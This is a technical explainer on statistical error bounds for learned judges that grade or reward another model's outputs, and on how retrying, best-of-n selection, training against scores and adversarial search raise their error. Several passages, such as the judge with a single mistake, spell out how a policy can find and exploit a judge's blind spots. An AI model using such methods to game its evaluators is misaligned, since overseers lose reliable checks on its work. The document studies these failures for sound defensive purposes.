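# Statistical guarantees for learned judges when inputs are optimized against them

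## What statistical guarantees say about a learned judge

A learned judge is a trained model that accepts, rejects or scores the outputs of another system, usually called the policy. Developers use learned judges to compare chatbots, to block bad answers before users see them, and to supply the reward when training a policy further. There are well-understood statistical bounds on how often a judge is wrong, but they concern outputs from a fixed source. They are much harder to apply once somebody selects outputs because the judge accepts them or scores them highly, or trains the policy to produce such outputs. How much of a bound still holds in that case depends on its exact wording.

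A tutoring service might use one language model, the policy, to write solutions to algebra problems and a second model, the judge, to grade them. The judge takes in a problem with a proposed solution and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". Accepting a wrong solution is a false accept, or soundness error, and rejecting a right one is a false reject, or completeness error. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. In the tutoring service, a false accept shows a student a wrong solution, while a false reject means a second look at a good one.

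A single error rate can hide this difference. If 90% of the policy's solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an error rate of only 10%, even though it accepts every wrong solution.

All the bounds below refer to a fixed test distribution D, from which the judge's training, held-out or calibration examples come. For the tutoring service, D might be the current policy's solutions to problems from last year's curriculum, each with a teacher's verdict.

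### Held-out error

The most direct way to learn how often a judge errs is to test it on examples that played no part in its training. The service draws n solutions independently from D, asks teachers to mark them, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the teachers. Call the observed share of mistakes L̂ and the true error rate over D simply L. Each held-out solution is then like one flip of a coin that comes up "mistake" with probability L, and the task is to estimate the coin's bias from n flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives the answer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

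L ≤ L̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Here δ is the chance, chosen in advance, that the sample is misleading. The bound holds for every D and for every kind of judge, from a threshold on one number to a large neural network. Seldin stresses that L is fixed and L̂ is random, so the bound means the sample probably does not understate the true error by more than the square-root term. With 3,000 held-out solutions and δ = 0.05, that term is 2.2 percentage points. If the judge got 60 of the 3,000 wrong, or 2%, its true error rate is at most 4.2% at 95% confidence.

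Hoeffding's inequality gives an unnecessarily wide margin when errors are rare, because it uses the same margin whether the judge errs half the time or almost never. The exact method finds the largest true error rate at which the probability of seeing so few mistakes is still at least δ. For 60 mistakes in 3,000, this upper bound is about 2.5%. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) traces the method to a 2005 tutorial by Langford and classifies it as a "test bound", which can be used to evaluate a finished classifier but not to train one.

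When the judge makes no mistake at all, the exact bound has a closed form. A judge with error rate r gets through n independent examples without a mistake with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that equal to δ and solving for r gives

r = 1 − exp( −ln(1/δ) / n ),

the formula that *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives as a lemma. With n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05 the result is 0.1%. Since ln 20 is close to 3, the bound at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, which statisticians know as the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million error-free examples to certify the same figure.

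The 0.1% covers false accepts and false rejects together. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong solutions that pass, so estimating it requires looking only at the wrong solutions. If only a tenth of the 3,000 were wrong, that leaves 300 examples, and zero mistakes among them bound the false-accept rate at about 1%. A better policy produces fewer wrong solutions, so a random sample gives a weaker bound unless someone deliberately collects more of them.

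The derivation also requires that nobody used the held-out examples to choose the judge. The held-out theorem in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states this as independence between the held-out set and the training set, but the requirement also rules out using the held-out set to choose between trained methods. Seldin describes a developer who tests one method on the test set, dislikes the result, tries another, and keeps whichever scores better. The chosen method's score is then too high, because luck on that sample helped it get chosen.

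If a developer compares M judges on the same sample, the guarantee can be corrected to cover all of them. By the union bound, the chance that the sample estimate is off by more than the margin for at least one judge is at most the sum of the chances for each judge. This replaces ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality with ln(M/δ), which widens the margin modestly. For example, choosing the best of twenty judges on 3,000 examples raises it from 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points. The correction is valid because the M judges were fixed before anyone looked at the sample.

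### The PAC bound for a judge that training selects

The same union bound can be extended to show how many labelled examples are enough for training itself to produce a good judge. Such results are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The learned rule is approximately correct if its error over D is at most ε, and the training procedure achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ.

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked this out for judges of step-by-step reasoning, which they call verifiers. A trace is a problem followed by a sequence of reasoning steps. The learner receives m labeled traces drawn independently from D. Each label marks the trace as sound or faulty and, if it is faulty, identifies the first bad step. The labels come from a perfect verifier that belongs to a known class H of candidates.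 A candidate verifier checks a trace one step at a time. It is correct on a sound trace if it accepts every step, and on a faulty trace only if the first step it rejects is the first bad step. A "simple verifier" is one that is incorrect with probability at most ε on a trace drawn from D.

For a finite class H, the number of labelled traces that suffices is

m = (1/ε) ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ),

and the learner's whole job is to output any member of H that makes no mistake on the training traces.

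The proof starts by defining a verifier as bad if its error over D is at least ε. A given bad verifier judges one random trace correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent traces with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad verifiers, so by the union bound, the chance that any of them judges the entire sample correctly is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every verifier that judges all the training traces correctly has error below ε, so the learner can pick any of them.

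Suppose each verifier in the class has a description 100 bits long, so that |H| = 2¹⁰⁰, and take ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives a sample size of about 7,200 labelled traces. This is small for a class with more than 10³⁰ members because the sample size depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

The number of traces needed is this small largely because H is assumed to contain a perfect verifier. Without that assumption, the learner can only pick the candidate with the fewest training mistakes, and the applicable result is the finite-class version of Hoeffding's inequality that Seldin proves. To guarantee that the true error exceeds the training error by no more than one percentage point, the learner then needs about 360,000 traces for the same class, fifty times as many as with the assumption.

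Some limit on H is unavoidable. In Seldin's example, a learner tries to predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or even day, using a class that contains every assignment of numbers to odd and even. With 2n students and a sample of n, some member of the class always fits the sample perfectly, so a perfect training score carries no information. That member can only guess for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its true error is at least one quarter.

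Infinite classes need a different measure of size. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible pattern. The rules can label a finite sample in only finitely many patterns. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of patterns grows slowly enough with the sample size for the union bound to work on patterns instead of individual rules. In the theorem of Balcan and colleagues, the VC dimension replaces ln|H| and is multiplied by the logarithm of the longest permitted trace length. The logarithm appears because the verifier may run once per step. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it gives a rate of growth rather than a specific number to plan with.

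Such counts are of little practical help for the judges in actual use. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a class of up to 2 to the power of 16 billion members, so the finite-class formula with ε = 0.01 requires more than a trillion labelled traces. Finer measures of complexity may give better bounds. Even so, a developer with a trained language-model judge will normally use a held-out sample, because the held-out bound does not depend on the size of the class.

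### Split conformal prediction as a cap on false accepts

Held-out and PAC bounds apply to a judge's verdicts as given. Many judges output a score instead, and the developer must choose a cut-off. Conformal prediction, a method that Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades, sets this cut-off so that a chosen error rate holds by construction.

In its textbook form, conformal prediction produces sets of candidate answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the split version. The analyst fits a model on one half of the data and uses it to define a score for how poorly an answer matches an input. She then computes this score on the other half, the calibration half, and takes a high quantile of the scores. The prediction set for a new input consists of every answer whose score does not exceed that quantile. This set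 contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, for any α chosen beforehand. We call this probability the set coverage. The guarantee holds for small samples, and it holds even if the fitted model is terrible, although the sets are then large.

The same construction can cap the false accepts of a judge. Let a higher score mean stronger approval.

1. Train the judge on one body of data and freeze it.
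2. Collect 99 solutions that teachers have marked wrong and that training did not use, and let the judge score them.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the threshold.
4. Accept a new solution only if its score lies strictly above the threshold.

Now suppose a new wrong solution is drawn in the same way as the 99. The calculation requires all 100 scores to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It passes only if it is higher than at least 95 of the old scores, which puts it in the top five ranks, so the probability of passing is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, because a passing score must be strictly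 above the threshold.

With n calibration examples and a target α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The lowest attainable α depends on n. With 99 wrong solutions as calibration examples, it is 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 999.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the judge. If the scores were pure noise, the 5% cap on false accepts would still hold, but the judge would also reject about 95% of the right solutions. The cap also doesn't limit the share of accepted solutions that are wrong to 5%. Suppose the policy answers 1,000 hard problems and gets 100 right. If the judge accepts 80 of the right solutions and 45 (5%) of the 900 wrong ones, then 36% of the 125 accepted solutions are wrong, even though the cap holds.

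The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over random draws, not for each particular case. These draws include the calibration sample. A developer draws her 99 wrong solutions once and keeps the resulting threshold, whose true false-accept rate may be above or below 5%. For independent examples with continuous scores, standard calculations put that rate above 5% in about 44% of calibration draws and above 9% in about one draw in twenty. The held-out bounds are stricter in this respect because they hold for the particular judge being tested with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the sample.

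The guarantee also averages over kinds of input. If a tenth of the wrong solutions are in geometry, a judge that accepts half of those and none of the rest meets the 5% cap. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk, Lei and Wasserman with showing that no method can guarantee set coverage for each input separately under arbitrary continuous distributions. Developers can guarantee the cap separately for a few groups they name in advance, using a calibration sample for each.

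### A guarantee built for language-model judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied these tools to the kind of judge that developers now use to evaluate chatbots, which takes in a query and two answers and outputs which answer is better. They count a judgment as an error if it differs from what most human annotators prefer, though the annotators may be mistaken. The judge also outputs a confidence score and abstains when this falls below a threshold λ. Jung and colleagues guarantee that, on the comparisons where the judge does not abstain, it agrees with the human preference with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

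To find λ, they start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and keep only the calibration comparisons that clear it. They count the judge's disagreements with people and compute the exact binomial upper bound on the true disagreement rate, the same bound that gave 2.5% for 60 mistakes in 3,000. Then they relax the threshold step by step and stop before the bound rises above α. For example, if 300 calibration comparisons clear a threshold and the target is 85% agreement with δ = 0.1, the judge may disagree with people on at most 36 of them, or 12%. The gap between 12% and the permitted 15% allows for the chance that the sample was lucky.

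A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence measure tracks how often the judge agrees with people. Two obvious measures, the probability GPT-4 gave its own verdict and the confidence it stated when asked, both badly overestimated that agreement. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different annotator, and used the agreement among these simulated annotators as the confidence. They also arranged judges in a cascade, in which a comparison goes to a cheap model first and moves on to a stronger one only if the cheap model is not confident enough.

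They tested the procedure on ChatArena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using 500 calibration comparisons and δ = 0.1. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

| Judge on ChatArena | Target agreement | Measured agreement | Share of comparisons judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 85% | 78.5% | 100% | 0% |
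| Cascade ending in GPT-4 | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% |

The splits met the target about as often as δ = 0.1 implies. A simpler method, which picks the threshold where the raw calibration error falls below α without the binomial margin, met the 85% target in only 54.4% of splits with GPT-4 as the judge. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, the cascade met a 90% target in 90.8% of splits while judging 55.7% of the comparisons.

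To meet the 85% target on ChatArena, the judge left more than a third of the comparisons unjudged. Its abstentions were related to human disagreement. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human labels at a 90% target, annotators agreed with one another less on the comparisons the judge had skipped (0.815 on average) than on those it had judged (0.902).

The theorem assumes that the calibration comparisons are independent draws from the distribution the judge will face. Jung and colleagues probed this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The target still held in more than 90% of splits, although the judge decided a slightly smaller share of the comparisons. This is encouraging for evaluating new chatbots, but the test was mild because no chatbot could revise or select its answers based on the judge's verdicts.

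### The shared premise

Each of these derivations requires the new input to be drawn in the same way as the old ones and independently of the fitted judge. In the held-out bound, the next solution is another flip of the same coin. The PAC proof ends with a statement about a fresh trace from D, and the rank argument requires the new solution to be exchangeable with the 99 old wrong solutions. Seldin states the sampling assumptions at the start of his chapter on generalization and warns that the results are invalid without them.

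The distribution can change even when no one is optimizing against the judge. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for such a change if the analyst knows how much more or less likely each input has become. Independence can fail when later inputs depend on the judge's earlier feedback. Balcan and colleagues describe a reasoning model that replaces each step the verifier marks as faulty and tries again until a trace passes. The feedback moves the traces away from D, and they point out that their theorem for simple verifiers gives no assurance about the trace that finally passes.

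The premise supports a claim about most inputs from D. Let B be the set of solutions on which a judge errs. An error rate of at most 0.1% means that B has probability at most 0.1% under D. We cannot tell from this which solutions B contains, or how many. The possible texts of even one page far outnumber those that D will ever produce, and B may include nearly all of the rest without noticeably raising the error rate. A guarantee for every input would require B to be empty, which no finite number of successful tests can establish without further assumptions about the judge or the task. Balcan and colleagues define an intermediate goal, the "trustable" verifier, which for most problems accepts no faulty trace, whoever wrote it. The tutoring service with its 3,000 clean tests has only the guarantee about most inputs. If the policy keeps writing as it did when the teachers marked the sample,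 the judge will err on at most about one solution in a thousand. The tests do not show how many wrong solutions the judge would accept from a policy optimized to find them.

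## What it means for inputs to be chosen adaptively

The tutoring service could draw next term's solutions from D and set them aside before training the judge. The proofs of the judge's bounds would still hold, because those solutions do not depend on which judge training produces. An adaptively chosen input does depend on the judge's verdicts, scores or parameters, so nobody can produce it until the judge exists.

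The bounds concern the probability that a judge J errs on an input x drawn from a distribution D independently of J. Under adaptive choice, x = A(J, r), where A is the procedure that picks the input and r is its randomness. If J errs on even one string, some procedure A outputs that string every time. A can be a person looking for loopholes, but it can also be a sampling loop or a training algorithm that nobody intended to exploit J's errors.

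### Five cases, by what the choice depends on

| Case | What the choice depends on | In the tutoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | Nothing about the judge | A new curriculum brings new kinds of problem |
| Selection by score | Scores of a batch of finished candidates | The policy writes 50 solutions and the student sees the one with the highest score |
| Retrying | Verdicts on earlier attempts | The policy revises a rejected solution until one passes |
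| Training | Scores of many outputs, over many updates | The judge's score is the policy's reward |
| Worst-case adversary | The judge's parameters | Someone with a copy of the judge searches it for wrong solutions that pass |

Drift is not adaptive in the strict sense, because the new solutions could still go into the envelope. The only problem is that they come from a distribution other than D.

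Selecting by score does not change the policy. All 50 candidates still come from D, and the judge's error rate on them is the one measured in the held-out test. But the student receives only the top-scoring candidate, and top-scoring candidates follow a different distribution, in which the judge's false accepts can be much more common.

Balcan and colleagues give two separate reasons why the guarantee lapses for the retry loop, in which a reasoning model replaces each rejected step until a trace passes. First, each new attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a faulty trace, and the loop stops as soon as it does. This would be true even if every attempt were a fresh draw from D. Second, revised attempts are not draws from D. Each one joins an opening that the verifier has already accepted to a step generated only because the verifier rejected the one it replaces. The training sample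 may contain very few such traces. A more representative sample of the policy's first attempts would not remove this distribution shift, because the judge's own feedback causes it.

Training against the scores changes the policy itself. Each update makes the policy more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones, including on problems where the judge has not scored any outputs yet. After thousands of updates, the policy may mostly write solutions of a kind it almost never wrote before.

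A worst-case adversary can search for mistakes without submitting anything. The "trustable" verifiers of Balcan and colleagues only partly address this case, because their guarantee requires problems to come from a fixed distribution and so doesn't cover an adversary who also picks the problem.

### A judge with a single mistake

Suppose a policy outputs twelve-digit strings, all equally likely under D and all wrong. The judge rejects every string except one, so its error rate over D is one in 10¹². A held-out test with a billion examples would miss the mistake 99.9% of the time, and having a 95% chance of catching it would take about three trillion examples. The test result would be correct, since the judge's error over D is negligible. But once a policy outputs the accepted string every time, the judge's on-policy error is 100%.

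How hard the accepted string is to find depends on what the judge outputs. Picking the best of 100 draws from D finds it with a probability of only one in ten billion. If the judge outputs only yes-or-no verdicts, retrying takes about half a trillion attempts on average. If it also outputs a score that rises with each digit matching the accepted string, a search can work out one position at a time, trying at most ten digits in each of the 12 positions, and finish within 120 attempts.

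Judging reasoning step by step can allow the same shortcut. Balcan and colleagues point out that a perfect stepwise verifier for problems with a single approved solution can be turned into a solver. The solver tries possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, then does the same for the second step, and so on. With 1,000 possible steps and solutions 20 steps long, this takes at most 20,000 queries, although there are 1,000²⁰ possible traces. They present this as a reason to hope that good verifiers can be used to train good reasoners. But if the verifier wrongly accepts some step, the same short search can end in a faulty trace.

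Adaptive choice removes the statistical guarantee but does not make failure certain. The judge with one mistake is practically safe against best-of-100 selection, but anyone who can read its parameters can exploit that mistake. Its held-out error rate is the same in both cases.

### Reusing a test set is a different problem

In statistics, "adaptive data analysis" usually refers to something else: the data stay fixed and the analyst chooses models adaptively. Seldin's developer, who kept trying new methods on one test set, is an example. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, define the situation by writing the t-th classifier as

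f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where the R's are the scores reported so far. Later classifiers then depend on the sample, so the simple correction for comparing M judges no longer applies.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how an ordinary workflow can make a held-out score misleading. Its simulation used 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets.

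Blum and Hardt's attack on competition leaderboards doesn't need attributes. A contestant submits random lists of labels, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them at each position. In their experiment, the vote scored much better than chance on the 4,000 labels the leaderboard used, but only at chance on 8,000 others.

The known rates show how much protection is possible. The first three rows come from *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) and the last from Blum and Hardt. All the rates omit constant factors, and the growth figure for the Ladder assumes n = 4,000.

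| How k models share n examples | Error of the reported scores | Growth from 10 to 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 1.7 times |
| Adaptive models, raw scores | at least √(k / n) | 10 times |
| Adaptive models, n/k fresh examples each | √(k log k / n) | 17 times |
| Adaptive models, the Ladder | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) | 1.1 times |

The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin η, and otherwise repeats the old one. The best score can improve only about 1/η times, so a contestant could see relatively few sequences of announcements. Each sequence determines the next submission, so the union bound has to cover only this limited set of submissions. However, the Ladder tracks only the best model so far. Blum and Hardt cite hardness results under which no efficient method can accurately score each of many more than n² adaptively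 chosen models.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added and counts the query toward the analyst's limit on such queries. The total number of queries can grow exponentially with n as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n². In the coin-flip experiment, a version with less noise than the proof requires reported valid accuracies.

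Both repairs have practical limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a contestant with M accounts raises the sample size the Ladder needs for error ε to roughly M/ε³. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) reports that worst-case bounds for noise-adding methods beat those for splitting the data only when samples are extremely large.

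When the repairs work, they restore a valid estimate of error on D. Both theorems concern that error, and neither bounds the error on inputs from anywhere else. A developer could tune a judge through a thousand versions, using the Ladder to report test error, and end up with one that errs on one string in 10¹². The reported error would correctly be close to zero, but a policy that had found the string would still pass every time. A fresh sample from D would completely fix the overfitting of a reused test set, but it would not help against adaptively chosen inputs, because it would almost certainly miss the string too.

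### Strategic classification

Two lines of research allow inputs to change in response to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

Their model is a game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 for accept and −1 for reject. A second player, Contestant, starts with an input x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. Contestant gains 2 by moving the verdict from −1 to +1, so it changes the input only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants the final verdict to match the correct verdict on the original x.

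Say a book costs 0.02 and the school wants to admit families that already own at least 50 books. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, so the school should announce a threshold of 149. Families with 50 books will then buy the 99 they lack, but families with 49 would need 100 and won't buy them.

The cost in this example is separable, meaning it has the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that uses a polynomial number of labelled examples to learn a classifier whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the best achievable. For general costs, even closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a local optimum is intractable under a standard complexity assumption.

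The positive result depends on changes having a high cost. If every change has a cost below 2, any classifier that accepts at least one input ends up accepting everyone, so Jury can only choose between accepting all and rejecting all. A language model that rewrites its solutions is close to this extreme. The formal model also ties the right verdict to the original input. That works for unread books but not as well for revised solutions, because a revision may turn a wrong solution into a right one.

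### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop the explicit costs. They assume only that deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution D(θ), and they evaluate the model by its average loss on that distribution, the performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split this risk into two parts. With φ the model deployed when the data were collected,

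Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ].

A held-out test estimates the first term. The bracketed term is the change in risk that deployment causes, and for the judge with one mistake it can be nearly all of the risk.

The main theorem covers repeated retraining, in which each round deploys a model, collects data from the distribution it produces, and fits the best model to those data. It assumes that when the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most a constant ε times that distance, where the distribution's movement is measured by how far probability mass has to travel. The loss must also be strongly convex with constant γ, so that it curves upward around its minimum, and smooth with constant β, so that its gradient changes gradually with the data and the parameters. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, a model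 that is optimal for the data it produces. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any of these conditions is dropped. In one example the model predicts a single number, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

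Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Under further conditions, every stable point lies within a distance proportional to ε of the model with the lowest performative risk. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case, with ε between γ/2β and γ/β, where methods that seek stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

Some of these assumptions fit a policy in training poorly. The map D(θ) has no memory, so the same judge must always produce the same distribution, but a policy's outputs also depend on how long it has trained. Strong convexity in the parameters is unrealistic for neural networks, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by making the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The bound on sensitivity is a more serious obstacle. If a small update to the judge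 moves its one mistake to a distant string, a policy that finds the new mistake moves all its outputs there, and the bound cannot hold with a small ε.

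## How selection and repeated attempts raise the error rate

Performative prediction assumes a limit on how far a model can move its own distribution. Two common procedures don't need this assumption because they determine the new distribution themselves: letting the policy retry until the judge accepts, and picking the best of several candidates. For both, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how far the error rate can rise, even though the judge never changes.

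### Retrying until the judge accepts

Suppose the tutoring service's judge accepts 1% of wrong solutions and all right ones. The policy writes a solution to a problem and, after each rejection, writes a new one from scratch. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right and f the judge's false-accept rate. An attempt produces a right, accepted solution with probability p and a wrong, accepted one with probability f(1 − p). The loop discards all other attempts, so the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

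f(1 − p) / ( p + f(1 − p) ).

| How often the policy is right | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| Never | 100% | 100 |

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact law for both quantities as part of a theory of the cost of running language-model agents.

The false-accept rate is 1% in every row. As with the conformal cap, limiting that rate doesn't limit the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, because that share also depends on how often the policy produces right solutions. False rejects raise the share too. If the judge passed only half of the right solutions, the 8% in the first row would become 15%.

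Suppose now that the service stops after N attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of ending with a right solution is then

(a/s) · ( 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ ),

where a is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but the share of right solutions among those that pass stays at a/s.

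The share of accepted solutions that are wrong stays constant as attempts increase only for a single problem. Suppose a service sets equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and each attempt by the policy is right half the time on easy problems and 0.1% of the time on hard ones. After one attempt per problem, about 3% of the accepted solutions are wrong, because nearly all of them are for easy problems. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually gets an accepted solution, so half of the accepted solutions are for hard problems, and 46% of the total are wrong.

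Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. HumanEval's original unit tests served as the judge, and a larger hidden set of tests determined which programs were correct. Although unit tests are not learned judges, the same arithmetic applies. They drew 200 programs per problem from each model, gave one point for a correct program, and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed the original tests. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models, it was zero once the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the credit for a correct one.

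They also found that when the model is weaker, a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Iyengar measured the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. Across 17 models on the same benchmark, this rate rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two results are compatible. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. Iyengar's result means that a false-accept rate measured on one policy may not hold for a better one, even before anyone optimizes against the judge.

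Combining the verdicts of several judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. A majority vote lowers the proportion of accepted answers that are right exactly when it multiplies the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of right answers accepted.

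Developers can forecast much of this from one round of judging. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) computes a predicted gain for 144 solver-verifier pairs and compares it with the actual gain from resampling until the verifier accepts. The two gains correlate considerably more strongly with ten attempts than with three, which is expected because the formula describes the limit of many attempts.

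### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n selection shows the student the highest-scoring of n candidates. Let B be the set of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and let ε be the probability of B under D. The density ratio of an output is its probability after selection divided by its probability under D.

For best-of-n, the density ratio is at most n. The procedure can return an output y only if at least one of the n draws produced it. Each draw produces y with probability D(y), so by the union bound the procedure returns y with probability at most n·D(y). Summing over the outputs in B shows that selection raises the error from ε to at most nε.

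*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs. If F(y) is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, provided no two outputs have the same score. When single outputs have negligible probability, the ratio of the best-of-n density to the original density becomes n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the result in this form. With n = 100, the top-scoring outputs become 100 times likelier, those at the 99th percentile become 37 times likelier, and those below about the 95th percentile become less likely.

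The effect of selection on the error rate therefore depends on how the errors score. If every output in B scores higher than every output outside it, selection returns an error whenever at least one of the n candidates lies in B, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the score is independent of membership in B, the error rate stays at ε. If many correct solutions score higher than the errors, selection reduces the error rate. The table uses ε = 1%. Its last column assumes that 30% of all draws are correct solutions that score higher than everything in B, and that everything in B scores higher than the remaining draws.

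| n | Ceiling nε | Errors score highest | Errors unrelated to score | Many right solutions score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 500 | No limit | 99% | 1% | Almost 0 |

The third column also assumes that each problem has the same share of errors. If the judge instead erred on every solution to 1% of the problems and on no solutions to the rest, best-of-n would leave the overall error rate at 1% for any n. The ceiling nε holds in either case.

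A similar calculation works for judges whose scores are off by varying amounts. Selecting the best of n candidates can multiply the score's mean squared error by at most n, so the root-mean-square error grows by at most a factor of √n. A judge with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could therefore have an error of 0.5 on the winners of best-of-100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the shortfall in true quality by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate, while the second grows as √n times the judge's error. The paper also constructs cases where the shortfall grows at that second rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the second term.

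### Bounds for any change of distribution

Best-of-n and retrying are special cases of a general calculation. Let e be the probability of B under the optimized policy. If no density ratio exceeds M, each output in B is at most M times likelier than before, so

e ≤ M·ε.

For retrying, M is 1/s, because discarding the rejected attempts multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/s. The policy that is right 0.1% of the time produces a wrong but accepted solution on about 1% of attempts, and 1/s is 91. The product is 91%, which matches the error rate in the first table, so the bound can be exact.

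The maximum ratio is a pessimistic measure because a single output can determine it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², uses the average density ratio over the optimized policy's own outputs, minus one. Huang and colleagues call this average the coverage coefficient, and a small value means that D represents the policy's outputs well. The corresponding bound, which Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, list among several, is

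e ≤ ε + √( ε(1 − ε)·χ² ).

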